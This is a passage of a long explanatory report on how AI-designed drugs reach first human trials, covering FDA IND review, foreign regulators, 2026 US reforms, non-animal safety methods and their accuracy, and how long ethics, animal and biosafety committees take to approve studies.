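- an investigator's brochure, which tells the doctors running the trial what the drug does in animals and, if anyone knows, in people
- a protocol for each planned study
- a description of how the company makes the drug and checks its identity, quality, purity and strength
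- the results of safety studies in animals and in the laboratory
- any earlier experience with the drug in people

No item on this list requires the sponsor to say how it found the molecule. The rationale comes closest, but a sponsor could provide it by explaining the disease and the drug's target without mentioning software. The amount of evidence FDA needs depends partly on the drug's novelty and its known or suspected risks. An AI-designed molecule unlike any drug in medical use may therefore need more safety data, but so would an equally novel molecule designed by a chemist.

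The sponsor or its representative must sign the IND, which identifies who will monitor the trial and who will evaluate new safety information. It must also give the names and qualifications of the people who evaluated the animal and laboratory results and concluded that the trial was reasonably safe to begin. Software could do most of that analysis, but a person must take responsibility for the conclusion.

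Phase 1, which includes the first trial in people, generally involves 20 to 80 volunteers or patients. The protocol can be fairly loose, except that it must describe safety monitoring in detail. It may give a method for choosing doses, with a planned maximum, instead of listing every dose. A sponsor could therefore propose that an algorithm choose each next dose, much as the up-and-down procedure does for rats. Raising the dose beyond what the protocol allows would require an amendment. If a change doesn't affect critical safety assessments, the sponsor can make it first and include it in a yearly report.

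### Thirty days of silence

FDA can clear a trial before the thirty days are up. It usually sends no formal letter. Sponsors treat the absence of a clinical hold as "no news is good news", according to *Can a protocol get IRB approval during the 30-day IND waiting period*, an explainer from WCG, a commercial ethics-review company.

FDA can put a phase 1 trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure is misleading or incomplete, or if the IND contains too little information to judge the risks. It can also put a trial for a life-threatening disease on hold if the trial excludes men or women only because they could have children. A design that cannot answer the trial's question justifies a hold only in phases 2 and 3. FDA's reviewers may therefore have to let a first trial go ahead even if they expect the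 drug to fail, and no one at the agency has to be convinced by an AI system's hypothesis.

Once FDA has imposed a hold, its silence no longer counts as permission. The agency has thirty days to answer a sponsor who has responded to all its objections, but the trial cannot start until FDA lifts the hold, even if the agency misses that deadline. Emergency research on patients who cannot consent also needs FDA's written authorization.

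After an IND takes effect, the sponsor can add another study of the same drug without a second thirty-day wait. It must send FDA the protocol and get the IRB's approval, in either order. FDA can still stop the study later by imposing a hold. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA defended its power to impose holds immediately by arguing that this process gives reviewers "little time to decide".

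If a trial may start unless the agency objects, an overworked agency can put volunteers at risk, because the trial can begin before a reviewer has looked at it properly. If the law requires the agency to approve the trial first, the sponsor has to wait instead. This difference would matter more if AI greatly increased the number of drugs ready for testing. FDA would have more applications to read in the same thirty days, and its reviewers might protect themselves by issuing more holds for insufficient information.

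### What the ethics board has to find

The IRB must find that the trial meets every criterion in FDA's regulation on ethics boards. The criteria include the balance of risks and benefits, informed consent, equitable selection of subjects, monitoring of the data for safety where appropriate, and protection of privacy. The trial must also have additional safeguards for people vulnerable to pressure. Penn IRB's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Research* (2023), a guide for the university's researchers, gives the rule that procedures must be "consistent with sound research design". The board therefore reviews the science too, since a trial that cannot produce an answer exposes people to risk needlessly.

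Under the regulation, a review board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board member therefore could not properly refuse a trial because they feared the consequences of letting software design medicines.

### How other countries authorize a first trial

Every system in this table includes an ethics committee. They differ in what the government's drug regulator does.

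| | Regulator's time limit | If the regulator does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | The trial may start, with IRB approval |
| European Union | 60 days, or up to 106 if there are questions | The lead country's conclusion becomes the decision |
| United Kingdom | 30 days, plus 10 after the sponsor answers any questions | The sponsor normally waits |
| China | 60 working days, or 30 for eligible innovative drugs | The trial may start, with ethics approval |
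| Australia | None for most trials, because the regulator only receives a notice | No answer needed |

Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a sponsor files one application for all the member states where it wants to run the trial. One of them, the reporting member state, assesses the science and safety on behalf of the others, and each country separately reviews matters such as consent forms and the suitability of the sites. If a country misses the deadline for its final decision, the reporting state's conclusion takes effect there. A trial can therefore be authorized without a country's explicit decision in the EU too, but only after at least one country has finished an assessment. The reporting state may take 50 extra days to consult experts on gene and cell therapies and biotechnology products. This extension could apply to an AI-designed antibody but normally not to an AI-designed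 pill.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would cut the 106-day maximum to 75 days for trials in several countries, still two and a half times the FDA's 30 days.

In the UK, new clinical trial regulations wrote the existing combined review into law on April 28, 2026. A sponsor makes one application, and the medicines regulator and an ethics committee give a joint decision. Because a trial can't start without explicit approval, a backlog at the regulator can delay it. In 2023 the regulator fell behind, and sponsors waited well beyond the usual time for permission.

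China required explicit approval until 2018, but a trial there can now proceed if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. In September 2025, China added a 30-working-day route for certain innovative drugs. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), which includes FDA, calls FDA's 30-day limit "comparable to China and Australia". But 30 working days is about six weeks, so FDA's formal deadline is shorter than China's fastest one. According to HHS, Chinese applicants must also commit to starting their trial within 12 weeks.

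In Australia, the human approval required for most trials comes from an ethics committee and the hospital or clinic hosting the trial, not from a government scientist. The committee reviews the science and safety as well as the ethics. The sponsor notifies the national regulator, which does not evaluate the data. HHS reports that approval under this scheme can take as little as 21 to 28 days and that trials begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits a final protocol. For the riskiest biological products, there is a separate route in which the regulator does assess the evidence.

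### American reforms in 2026

American officials think that first trials start too slowly in the United States, mainly because of delays before and after FDA's thirty-day review. In the plan it announced on June 22, 2026, HHS calculates that sponsors take an average of 380 days from requesting a pre-IND meeting, at which FDA gives advice, to submitting the IND. They may wait up to 60 days for the meeting. After the thirty days, ethics approval and contract negotiations can add as many as 13 months.

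Officials have not used the first of these figures consistently. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, quotes then-FDA commissioner Martin Makary as giving about 380 days for the US and 220 for China. Makary's figure ends with FDA's go-ahead, while HHS's ends when the sponsor submits the IND. The sponsor spends much of that time running safety studies and learning to manufacture the drug, so the figure doesn't measure how long FDA keeps companies waiting.

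HHS argues that some of this work is unnecessary this early. FDA had never clearly set out what a first trial needs, so companies guessed and overestimated. Some submit more than six months of data on whether the drug stays stable in storage, although FDA recommends only enough to cover the trial. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) announced a web page that clarifies the manufacturing requirements, and estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what phase 1 requires. If that is right, clearer instructions would save far more time than abolishing the thirty-day review.

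FDA is also testing a new way of preparing INDs. In a pilot that FDA (2026) opened to applications on September 15, a sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or a contract research company. The institution advises on the application, and FDA comments on each part as it becomes ready. Wicks (2026) notes in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the thirty-day review is unchanged and starts only when the IND is complete. Meanwhile, the institution could help start the ethics review and contracts, and FDA acknowledged that some of the largest savings may come from these steps.

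Applications to the pilot were due October 30. RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot* reports that the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, described significant public interest. Results will take longer because the pilot has to follow drugs from an early stage to their first trial.

*Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026), a comment from the National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, opposed the pilot as proposed but accepted that such partnerships could improve applications. Wicks asked how FDA would handle conflicts of interest. A contract research company that advises a sponsor may also hope to run its trials, a problem similar to the one with commercial biosafety committees. The danger is smaller in the pilot because FDA can still stop the trial.

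Some members of Congress want to go further. Cooley describes a draft bill from Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, that is modeled on Australia's scheme and would have FDA try out oversight by outside organizations. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, proposed a pilot of faster clearance for low-risk phase 1 trials, and the House Appropriations Committee encouraged FDA to try an Australian-style notification system. FDA has also asked Congress for an optional, faster IND route based on risk. None of these proposals had the force of law when Cooley described them in July.

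HHS is also considering a rule under which a single IRB would serve as the board of record for a trial with several sites, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that the change requires formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. Fewer boards would review the same trial, but one IRB would still have to approve it.

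### FDA's guidance on AI leaves out discovery

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as drafting an application, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

For the uses it does cover, the draft recommends seven steps. The sponsor defines the question, defines the model's role, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans how to show that the model is credible for that purpose, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants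 are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction and can therefore skip observation in a clinic after taking the drug. The risk is high because the model alone would determine who goes home, and a wrong prediction could lead to a participant's death.

Suppose the start-up in the earlier example used one AI model to design its anti-inflammatory protein and another to predict a safe starting dose. The draft would cover the dosing model if the start-up offered its prediction to FDA as evidence, but it would not cover the design model. This distinction is sensible for the volunteers' safety. The safety studies have to detect any liver damage, for example, whether a chemist or a computer designed the protein, and FDA would not learn much about that risk from knowing how the design model worked.

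No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, a 2026 overview from Drug Discovery News, lists the draft as unfinished. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten broad principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, but these did not replace the draft. They cover AI that generates or analyzes evidence in the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases, and again do not list discovery.

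The final guidance may also have lost some of its supporters. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and Makary had all left, although Diamantas said AI remained a top priority. Following an executive order, FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", so anyone looking for the current documents will have to search for that term.

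FDA has shown more interest in AI that helps run a first trial than in AI that designed the molecule. In April 2026 it asked for comments on a pilot in which AI would support dose selection, safety monitoring, recruitment, and decisions about whether to continue developing a drug. Cooley reports that the agency received nearly 200 responses. FDA has a stronger reason to examine AI used in a trial because it could affect volunteers directly.

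### How much of the path is the regulator's review?

Rentosertib is the best-documented example of an AI-discovered drug. Insilico Medicine used one of its own AI systems to identify an enzyme called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and another to design a molecule to block the enzyme. The company says it chose a drug candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after it began searching for a target. In November 2021, eight healthy volunteers in Australia became the first people to receive the drug, at a very small dose. A conventional phase 1 trial began in New Zealand in February 2022.

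Discovery therefore took about two-thirds of the 27 months to the first dose. Safety studies, manufacture, trial preparation and ethics review took the other nine months or so. Because the first trial was in Australia, the national regulator probably did not need to evaluate the drug. If Insilico had waited another thirty days for FDA review after those 27 months, the review would have taken less than 4% of the total time.

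That share would rise if AI made discovery faster and nothing else changed. With two months of discovery, nine months of other preparation and one month at FDA, the review would take up about 8% of the path. If the review were instead an EU one lasting the full 106 days, it would be nearly a quarter. The nine months of preparation would still be the longest part in either case, and shortening them depends mostly on animal testing and manufacturing.

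The later trials took much longer than the wait for permission. Insilico dosed its first phase 2 patients in 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. The trial, which mainly assessed safety, gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 milliliters in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, while those on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

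Fast discovery does not guarantee a useful drug. In early 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo announced that DSP-1181, a compound they had designed with AI to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering phase 1. The research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped the compound after phase 1 because it did not meet the criteria for going further.

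AI-designed antibodies have reached trials more recently. In May 2025 Absci, an American company, began dosing volunteers with ABS-101, an antibody intended for inflammatory bowel disease. Late that year Generate:Biomedicines moved into phase 3 with an antibody for severe asthma that it had engineered with machine learning.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

In a much-cited 2024 paper in *Drug Discovery Today*, analysts at Boston Consulting Group found that 75 molecules from "AI-native" biotechnology companies and their partners had entered trials since 2015, and that 67 were still in trials in 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded, well above the usual industry rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

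The phase 2 sample is too small to support strong conclusions. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The phase 1 result is more certain, but passing phase 1 mainly shows that people tolerate a drug. It provides little evidence about whether AI has found the right target, which phase 2 begins to test.

The definition of "AI-discovered" also matters. The analysts selected companies first and then counted their molecules, including drugs whose target AI had found, drugs AI had designed, and older drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. An older drug has often been through safety trials already, so it should pass phase 1 more easily. The definition also excludes drugs that large pharmaceutical companies designed with their own AI tools. As more of the industry uses such tools, comparing AI-discovered drugs with the rest will become harder, and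 FDA's application form will not help because it doesn't require applicants to say whether a drug was discovered with AI.

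## Can computer models replace the animal tests that drug regulators have required?

Most of the safety evidence in an investigational new drug application (IND) has traditionally come from animal tests. Since 2022, American law has explicitly let companies use computer models and human cells instead. These methods already replace animal tests for a few kinds of harm, such as skin allergy, but they don't yet cover everything a company needs to know before giving people a new drug for months.

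### What a first trial has needed

For most pills, companies follow a guideline agreed by regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan. They give repeated doses to two species, a rodent and a non-rodent such as the dog or monkey, for at least as long as the volunteers will take the drug and normally for at least two weeks. They also test the drug's effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. They usually study cancer risk and long-term use later, during human trials. Many antibodies bind their target only in people and monkeys, so companies may test those in monkeys alone.

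The results help set the first human dose. FDA's traditional method is to take the highest dose that did the animals no harm, adjust it for body surface area and divide by a safety factor of at least ten. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, multiplying by 6/37 adjusts it to about 8 for a person, and dividing by ten gives about 0.8.

Species Unite's *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0* dates the animal-testing mandate to 1938. Congress passed a drug law that year after more than 100 people died from a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid and not tested on animals. But that law only required evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Congress explicitly mentioned animal tests in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, when it made human trials conditional on reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". Neither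 law specified which species or studies to use. Those came from regulations, guidelines and what FDA's reviewers were used to seeing.

### What Congress changed in 2022

The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which Congress passed as part of a spending law in December 2022, replaced that phrase with "nonclinical tests". It defined these to include cell-based tests, organ chips, computer modeling and animal tests. It also let makers of biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs, support their applications without animal studies.

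The law did not ban animal tests or require FDA to accept any particular alternative. FDA can still impose a clinical hold if it finds the evidence inadequate. A company that skips a monkey study therefore risks a delay that may cost more than the study, which gives it a reason to keep doing such studies.

### Measures since 2025

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
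| FDA roadmap, April 2025 | Make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years | A plan, not binding |
| FDA draft on antibodies, December 2025 | Shorten or drop long monkey studies | Nonbinding draft |
| FDA draft on validating alternatives, March 2026 | Explain what evidence a new method needs | Nonbinding draft |
| FDA draft on cancer drugs, May 2026 | Reduce animal studies for biological and conjugated drugs | Nonbinding draft |
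| FDA rule on terminology, September 2026 | Replace "animal" with "nonclinical" in the regulations | Due to take effect on February 4, 2027 |
| FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Order FDA to make that change | Apparently not yet law |
| NIH measures, 2025–26 | Favor non-animal methods in research grants | Affect only those seeking NIH money |
| UK strategy, November 2025 | Set dates for ending particular tests | Government policy, not law |
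| EU roadmap, promised in 2023 | Phase out animal tests of chemical safety | A plan, which changes no law by itself |

FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), a progress report published a year after the roadmap, marks every first-year goal as achieved or exceeded. Some of these achievements are modest. One is the first AI tool FDA has qualified for drug development, but it helps pathologists score liver biopsies from trial patients and replaces no animal test. Another is the antibody draft, which FDA does not appear to have finalized.

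That draft would cut monkey studies from six months to three, or sometimes eliminate them (Hayes 2025, *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing*). The draft covers only antibodies with a single target. Six-month studies normally support longer trials and licensing, so shortening them saves animals and money but usually does not let the first trial start sooner. The May 2026 draft extends the approach to some cancer drugs that the earlier draft leaves out, such as antibodies with a toxic drug attached. Drug-industry and laboratory-animal groups ask FDA to give companies flexibility in choosing when to rely on animals (RAPS, *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*).

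The terminology rule is FDA's only measure that would change binding text. The agency issued it as a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes it expects to be uncontroversial. According to *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc, FDA is accepting comments until December 7 and will withdraw the rule if it receives significant adverse ones. FDA (2026) stresses that the rule does not "change evidentiary standards". It gives companies clearer wording but does not make any additional methods acceptable.

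The Modernization Act 3.0 would give FDA a year to make much the same change. The Senate passed its bill in December 2025 and the House passed its own in July 2026, but the Senate still had to vote on the House version. The rest of the program depends heavily on FDA's leadership, which keeps changing. Makary, who launched the roadmap, resigned in May. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that his acting successor, Diamantas, left on December 4 and Sara Brenner took over.

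NIH can influence what researchers develop, but not what FDA accepts. At a July 2025 workshop, an NIH official announced that the agency would no longer fund drug-development proposals that rely only on animals, according to RAPS's *FDA, NIH officials look to curb animal testing*. However, the article quotes the official as saying only that new funding opportunities should include language on "consideration" of other methods. NIH has since opened an office to develop and validate such methods (NIH, 2026).

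The British strategy aims to end animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026, and by 2030 to reduce studies that track how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and monkeys. A binding rule in the EU's 2010 directive on animal research already goes further than anything in American law. It bars researchers from using live animals if EU legislation recognizes another way to get the same result. Official recognition of a computer model could therefore make the animal test illegal in the EU, whereas in the United States it would let the company choose between the two.

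### How the methods work

**Models of a drug's movement and action.** A physiologically based model represents the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow. For an organ that doesn't break the drug down, the basic equation is

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_in − C/K)

V is the organ's volume, C the drug's concentration in it, Q the blood flow, C_in the concentration in the arriving blood, and K a measure of how strongly the tissue holds the drug compared with blood. For the liver, the modeler subtracts a term for the drug that the liver destroys. Organ sizes and blood flows come from measurements in people, while the values specific to the drug come from laboratory tests or from software that predicts them from its structure. A computer solves the equations together to calculate the concentration in each organ over time.

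A second model predicts the drug's effect from its concentration. For an antibody, the simplest version calculates the share of target molecules that the antibody occupies, C/(C + K_d), where C is the antibody's concentration and K_d is the concentration at which it occupies half of them.

This formula could have shown the danger before one of the worst accidents in a first-in-human trial. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. All six suffered a violent immune reaction and organ failure, although monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, less than a tenth of what the traditional calculation from the monkey data allowed. In a 70-kilogram person, that dose gives about 19 nanomoles per liter of plasma. With a K_d of about 1.9 nanomoles per liter, the antibody would have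 occupied about 90% of its targets at once. European regulators responded by recommending that companies also calculate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect, and start there if the drug is risky.

**Simulated heart cells.** Many drugs block the heart channel hERG, but not all of them cause dangerous heart rhythms. The blood-pressure drug verapamil blocks hERG strongly but has a fairly low risk of causing them because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect. Researchers therefore measure a drug's effect on several channels and reduce the matching electrical currents in a mathematical model of a human heart cell. The computer then calculates the cell's voltage during each heartbeat to show whether the cell takes too long to recover or fires abnormally.

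Developers train a machine-learning model on compounds whose toxicity is known, using their chemical structures and sometimes laboratory results. The model then estimates a new compound's risk from similar compounds in the training data. It can screen millions of structures before anyone makes them, but its estimates are least reliable for molecules unlike any in the training data.

An organ chip is a small device in which human cells grow in channels while fluid flows past them. It is a laboratory experiment rather than a computer model, but computer models can help interpret its results. A liver chip can show the concentration above which a drug causes damage, but not the dose that would produce that concentration in a patient's liver. A physiological model can estimate that dose.

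### How FDA judges a method

FDA judges whether a model is reliable for a context of use, meaning a particular question in a particular decision, rather than reliable in general. FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (March 2026 draft) gives examples such as choosing a dose, deciding how closely to monitor patients, or justifying why testing in a certain animal species would add nothing. The same liver chip might be good enough to support extra blood tests in a trial but not to replace a monkey study, because a wrong result from the chip could leave volunteers with no other protection if the monkey study had been dropped.

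The draft also asks for:

- **human relevance**, for instance whether a liver model contains the cell types that matter and still makes albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells produce
- **technical detail**, including whether results stay stable when the laboratory uses new batches of cells
- **fitness for purpose**, with evidence that the method identifies risk at least as well as the established test, if there is one

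The plastic in some organ chips absorbs drugs, so the cells may receive a lower dose than researchers think, and a toxic compound can look safe.

The draft distinguishes validation, which establishes that a method is accurate and reliable for a stated use, from qualification, which is FDA's formal decision that companies may rely on a tool for that use in drug development. A company can submit results from a method that has been neither validated nor qualified, and FDA weighs those results with everything else known about the drug. This flexibility makes it easier to start using new methods, but a company cannot be sure in advance that a reviewer will be satisfied. AACR (2026), an association of cancer researchers, asked for more clarity about context of use and suggested covering computer models in other guidance. A company with an AI toxicity model may currently have to read both this draft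 and the January 2025 draft on AI.

### How well do they predict harm?

Sensitivity is the share of harmful substances that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears.

The best-known organ-chip study appeared in 2022. Researchers led by Emulate, the company that makes the chips, tested 27 drugs on 870 liver chips without telling the laboratory staff which drugs were toxic. The chips had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%. But the set was small, and even a perfect record on ten harmless drugs would be compatible with a true specificity of about 70%. Many of the toxic drugs had reached patients because animal tests had not stopped them, so the study shows that chips can detect some toxicity that animal tests miss. It doesn't show how often chips miss toxicity that animal tests would detect. FDA scientists worked with Emulate on a November 2025 paper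 that identified problems in measuring standard signs of liver injury on the chip. A liver chip had reached the final stages of qualification by April 2026, but Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) still described qualification as pending in October.

Machine learning has been less accurate on liver injury. In 2024, Srijit Seal and colleagues trained a model called DILIPredictor on 888 compounds and tested it on 223 others. With flags limited to the compounds it ranked as most dangerous, the model flagged toxic compounds at 2.68 times the rate of harmless ones. If half of a company's compounds were toxic, a flag would raise the probability that a given compound is toxic from 50% to about 73%. That is useful for deciding what to test next, but weak grounds for giving a drug to a volunteer. Newer models may do better, but data would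 still be scarce, because scientists have reliable records of liver safety in people for little more than a thousand drugs.

Heart-cell models have done well because researchers understand how drugs disturb heart rhythm. In a 2017 study, Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 drugs on 1,213 virtual heart cells, each with slightly different properties, and classified the drugs' known risk of causing abnormal rhythms with 89% accuracy. FDA scientists later ran a stricter test. They first used 12 drugs to fix their model and its passing scores, so that they couldn't adjust either one to get the right answers. They then applied the model to 16 other drugs, and it met every target.

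Skin allergy testing is the clearest case of replacement. An OECD guideline combines three laboratory tests, which measure whether a chemical binds to proteins, activates skin cells and activates immune cells, and uses the result given by at least two of them. Another version combines two laboratory tests with a computer prediction. Compared with human data, the two-out-of-three method had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88%, while the standard mouse test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 22%. Both specificity figures come from a handful of harmless substances, but the laboratory method is at least a credible substitute, and FDA has accepted methods of this kind in place of mouse tests.

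According to FDA's progress report, validated alternatives don't yet exist for chronic toxicity or for developmental toxicity, which is harm to an embryo or fetus.

### Are animals a good standard?

The FDA argues that animal tests predict human results poorly because more than 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. But many of those drugs failed because they didn't work, which a safety study isn't meant to detect. The figure also leaves out drugs that companies abandoned because they harmed animals. Nobody knows how many of those would have harmed people, so the failure rate doesn't measure the sensitivity or specificity of animal tests.

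Direct comparisons of animal and human results provide better evidence. In a 2000 survey of 150 drugs that had proved toxic in people, Harry Olson and colleagues found that tests in rodents and non-rodents together had pointed to 71% of the human toxicities, compared with 43% for rodents alone. A 2017 analysis of 182 drugs by a consortium of pharmaceutical companies was more favorable to animal tests. When animals showed no toxicity in a given organ system, people in the first trials showed none there 86% of the time, but when animals did show toxicity, people showed it 43% of the time. Animal tests are thus more reliable for clearing a drug for a short, closely watched trial than for identifying which harms people will suffer. The 86% figure is also easier to achieve, since most organs come to no harm in such trials whatever the animals show.

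Animal tests don't always give the same result when repeated, either. Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018) found that repeats of standard animal tests matched 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the test. A model trained on such results can learn the errors in them.

The main argument for keeping some animal studies is that a model contains only the mechanisms its builders thought of. The calculation for TGN1412 works because people knew what the antibody's target did. A pathologist who examines dozens of tissues from a treated rat can find damage in an organ nobody suspected, perhaps caused by a substance the liver made from the drug. A liver chip cannot show a seizure or a fall in blood pressure.

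Animal tests can miss unfamiliar mechanisms too. Cytel's *The FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2025) lists drugs that looked safe in animals and later proved toxic in people. One was fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that killed five of 15 patients in a 1993 trial. Their livers failed after at least about two months of treatment, which is longer than most cell tests run, so an ordinary chip experiment might well have missed the toxicity too.

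Tests on human cells are not automatically better than animal tests. According to FDA's progress report, the TGN1412 disaster led to tests on human blood and immune cells that can now predict such reactions. But the title of the paper the report cites calls whole-blood versions "poorly predictive" of what happened. Researchers had to find the right cells and conditions after they knew which reaction they were looking for.

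### What happens to the sign-offs

Replacing an animal study removes some human approvals, depending on what takes its place.

| Source of the safety evidence | Animal committee (IACUC) | GLP signatures | FDA and ethics board (IRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats or monkeys | Required | Required | Required |
| Human cells or an organ chip | None | Usually required | Required |
| Computer model alone | None | Probably none | Required |

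Good laboratory practice (GLP) also applies to safety tests in cells, so a chip study meant for FDA would normally still need the signatures. A simulation doesn't expose cells or animals to the drug, so it seems to fall outside the rules. GLP then wouldn't require anyone to sign the plan or check the work, though FDA could ask for something similar.

Replacing only some animal tests reduces the number of animals used more than the number of approvals required. If the start-up with the anti-inflammatory protein cut its monkey study from six months to three, it would need the same signatures. If it dropped the monkeys but kept the rats, the contractor would still need an approved protocol and a signed GLP study. The animal committee's approval is required as long as any animals are used.

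FDA still decides whether the trial can go ahead, but it relies more on the model. The company and the ethics board must also still assess the trial's risks, though few board members could evaluate a heart-cell simulation. FDA plans to pilot a specialist team that would help its reviewers assess alternative methods across different diseases. Under qualification, experts would examine a tool once and companies could then use it for hundreds of drugs, so an error in that decision could affect all of them.

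AI-designed drugs create a further problem if the same model is used both to select a molecule and to show that it is safe. Suppose an AI system designs 10,000 molecules, of which 3,000 are toxic, and a safety model catches 90% of the toxic ones. The 300 it misses stay on the list, and they will all pass again if the company reruns the model for its IND. An accuracy of 90% on ordinary drugs would falsely reassure FDA about these molecules, because the company has already removed every toxic one that the model could detect. The reviewer would need evidence from a test that makes different errors, such as a chip, another model trained on separate data, or an animal.

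## How much time do the approvals take?

At institutions that publish figures, committees usually take three weeks to three months to approve a new protocol. A change to an approved protocol takes from a day to about eight weeks. How much this slows research depends on how many experiments each approval covers and whether the laboratory could otherwise have started sooner.

### Animal research

Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) took an average of 49 days to approve an animal protocol in fiscal year 2026, up from 37 days in fiscal year 2023, according to WashU's *Fiscal Year 2026 IACUC Office Metrics* and *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics*. The number of submissions was almost the same in both years (2,071 and then 2,082), so volume does not explain why the wait grew by about a third.

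Amendments took 12 days on average in 2026. Those that staff could handle took 2.6 days, those that a veterinarian verified took 5.5, and those that went to a designated member or the full committee took 29. If these figures are means, between 28% and 36% of amendments must have gone to a designated member or the full committee.

Delegated review can be slow. Designated members review new animal protocols at Indiana University's Indianapolis campus. The university's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* for fiscal 2025 gives quarterly medians of a week or less to first review and 47 to 55 days to approval. Most of the wait came after the first review, presumably while researchers and reviewers exchanged questions and revisions. UCSF's *FAQs* give averages of 10 to 12 weeks for a new protocol and 2 to 8 weeks for a modification.

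The available figures for British project licences are mostly targets. According to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024 (accessible)* (2026), inspectors aim to review an application within 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex. The same period applies again to each revised version. Jarvis (2025), a minister, told Parliament in *Animal Experiments* that applications went through an average of 2.55 versions before the regulator granted them. If each version took the full 40 days, the regulator would have the application for an average of 102 working days, or about 20 weeks, not counting the time applicants spend on revisions. Many reviews are probably faster than that, but the total wait is still likely to be longer than 40 days.

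### Biosafety committees

Few biosafety committees publish their approval times, and many may not measure them. Advarra's *Improving Study Activation Time for Gene Therapy Research* describes a survey in which 88% of respondents with an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) had no target or performance measure for how long the committee took. Advarra sells biosafety reviews, so it benefits if local committees look badly managed, but the scarcity of published figures fits its finding.

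In fiscal 2024, Indiana University's Bloomington biosafety committee approved ten new registrations after full-committee review, with a median time of 57 days and a mean of 88. Another 22 went to a biosafety officer and took a median of 26 days. Amendments took a median of 39 days with the committee and 4 with the officer. The officer route handled 345 of the year's 375 completed submissions, so most did not have to wait for a committee meeting.

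Earlier years were similar. Indiana University's fiscal 2022 report gives quarterly medians of 53 to 59 days for full-committee approval in Bloomington, and its fiscal 2020 report gives 35 to 44 days for the Indianapolis campus. In the 2022 report, the quarterly medians for confirming that a Bloomington study was exempt were 38 to 41 days. The NIH guidelines do not require anyone to confirm an exemption, so a university that insists on it can delay exempt work almost as long as work that needs approval.

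Elsewhere, researchers have to estimate approval times from advice and meeting schedules. UNC Charlotte's *IBC Review Processes* advises allowing three to six weeks for work at biosafety levels 2 and 3. CU Anschutz's *2026 Institutional Biosafety Committee Schedule* lists monthly meetings, each with a deadline about a month earlier. An application that arrived on October 17, 2026, one day after the deadline for the November meeting, would wait 65 days for the meeting on December 21.

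### Ethics boards

Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, records how long each application spends with its ethics office and how long it spends with everyone else, including the study team and the sponsor. According to Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*, new studies that went to the full institutional review board (IRB) took a median of 73 days in 2025, up from 64 in 2024. The increase came almost entirely from everyone else, whose median rose from 25 days to 33, while the office's rose from 39 to 40. The median for expedited reviews fell from 65 days to 45 because the office halved its own time from 40 days to 20.

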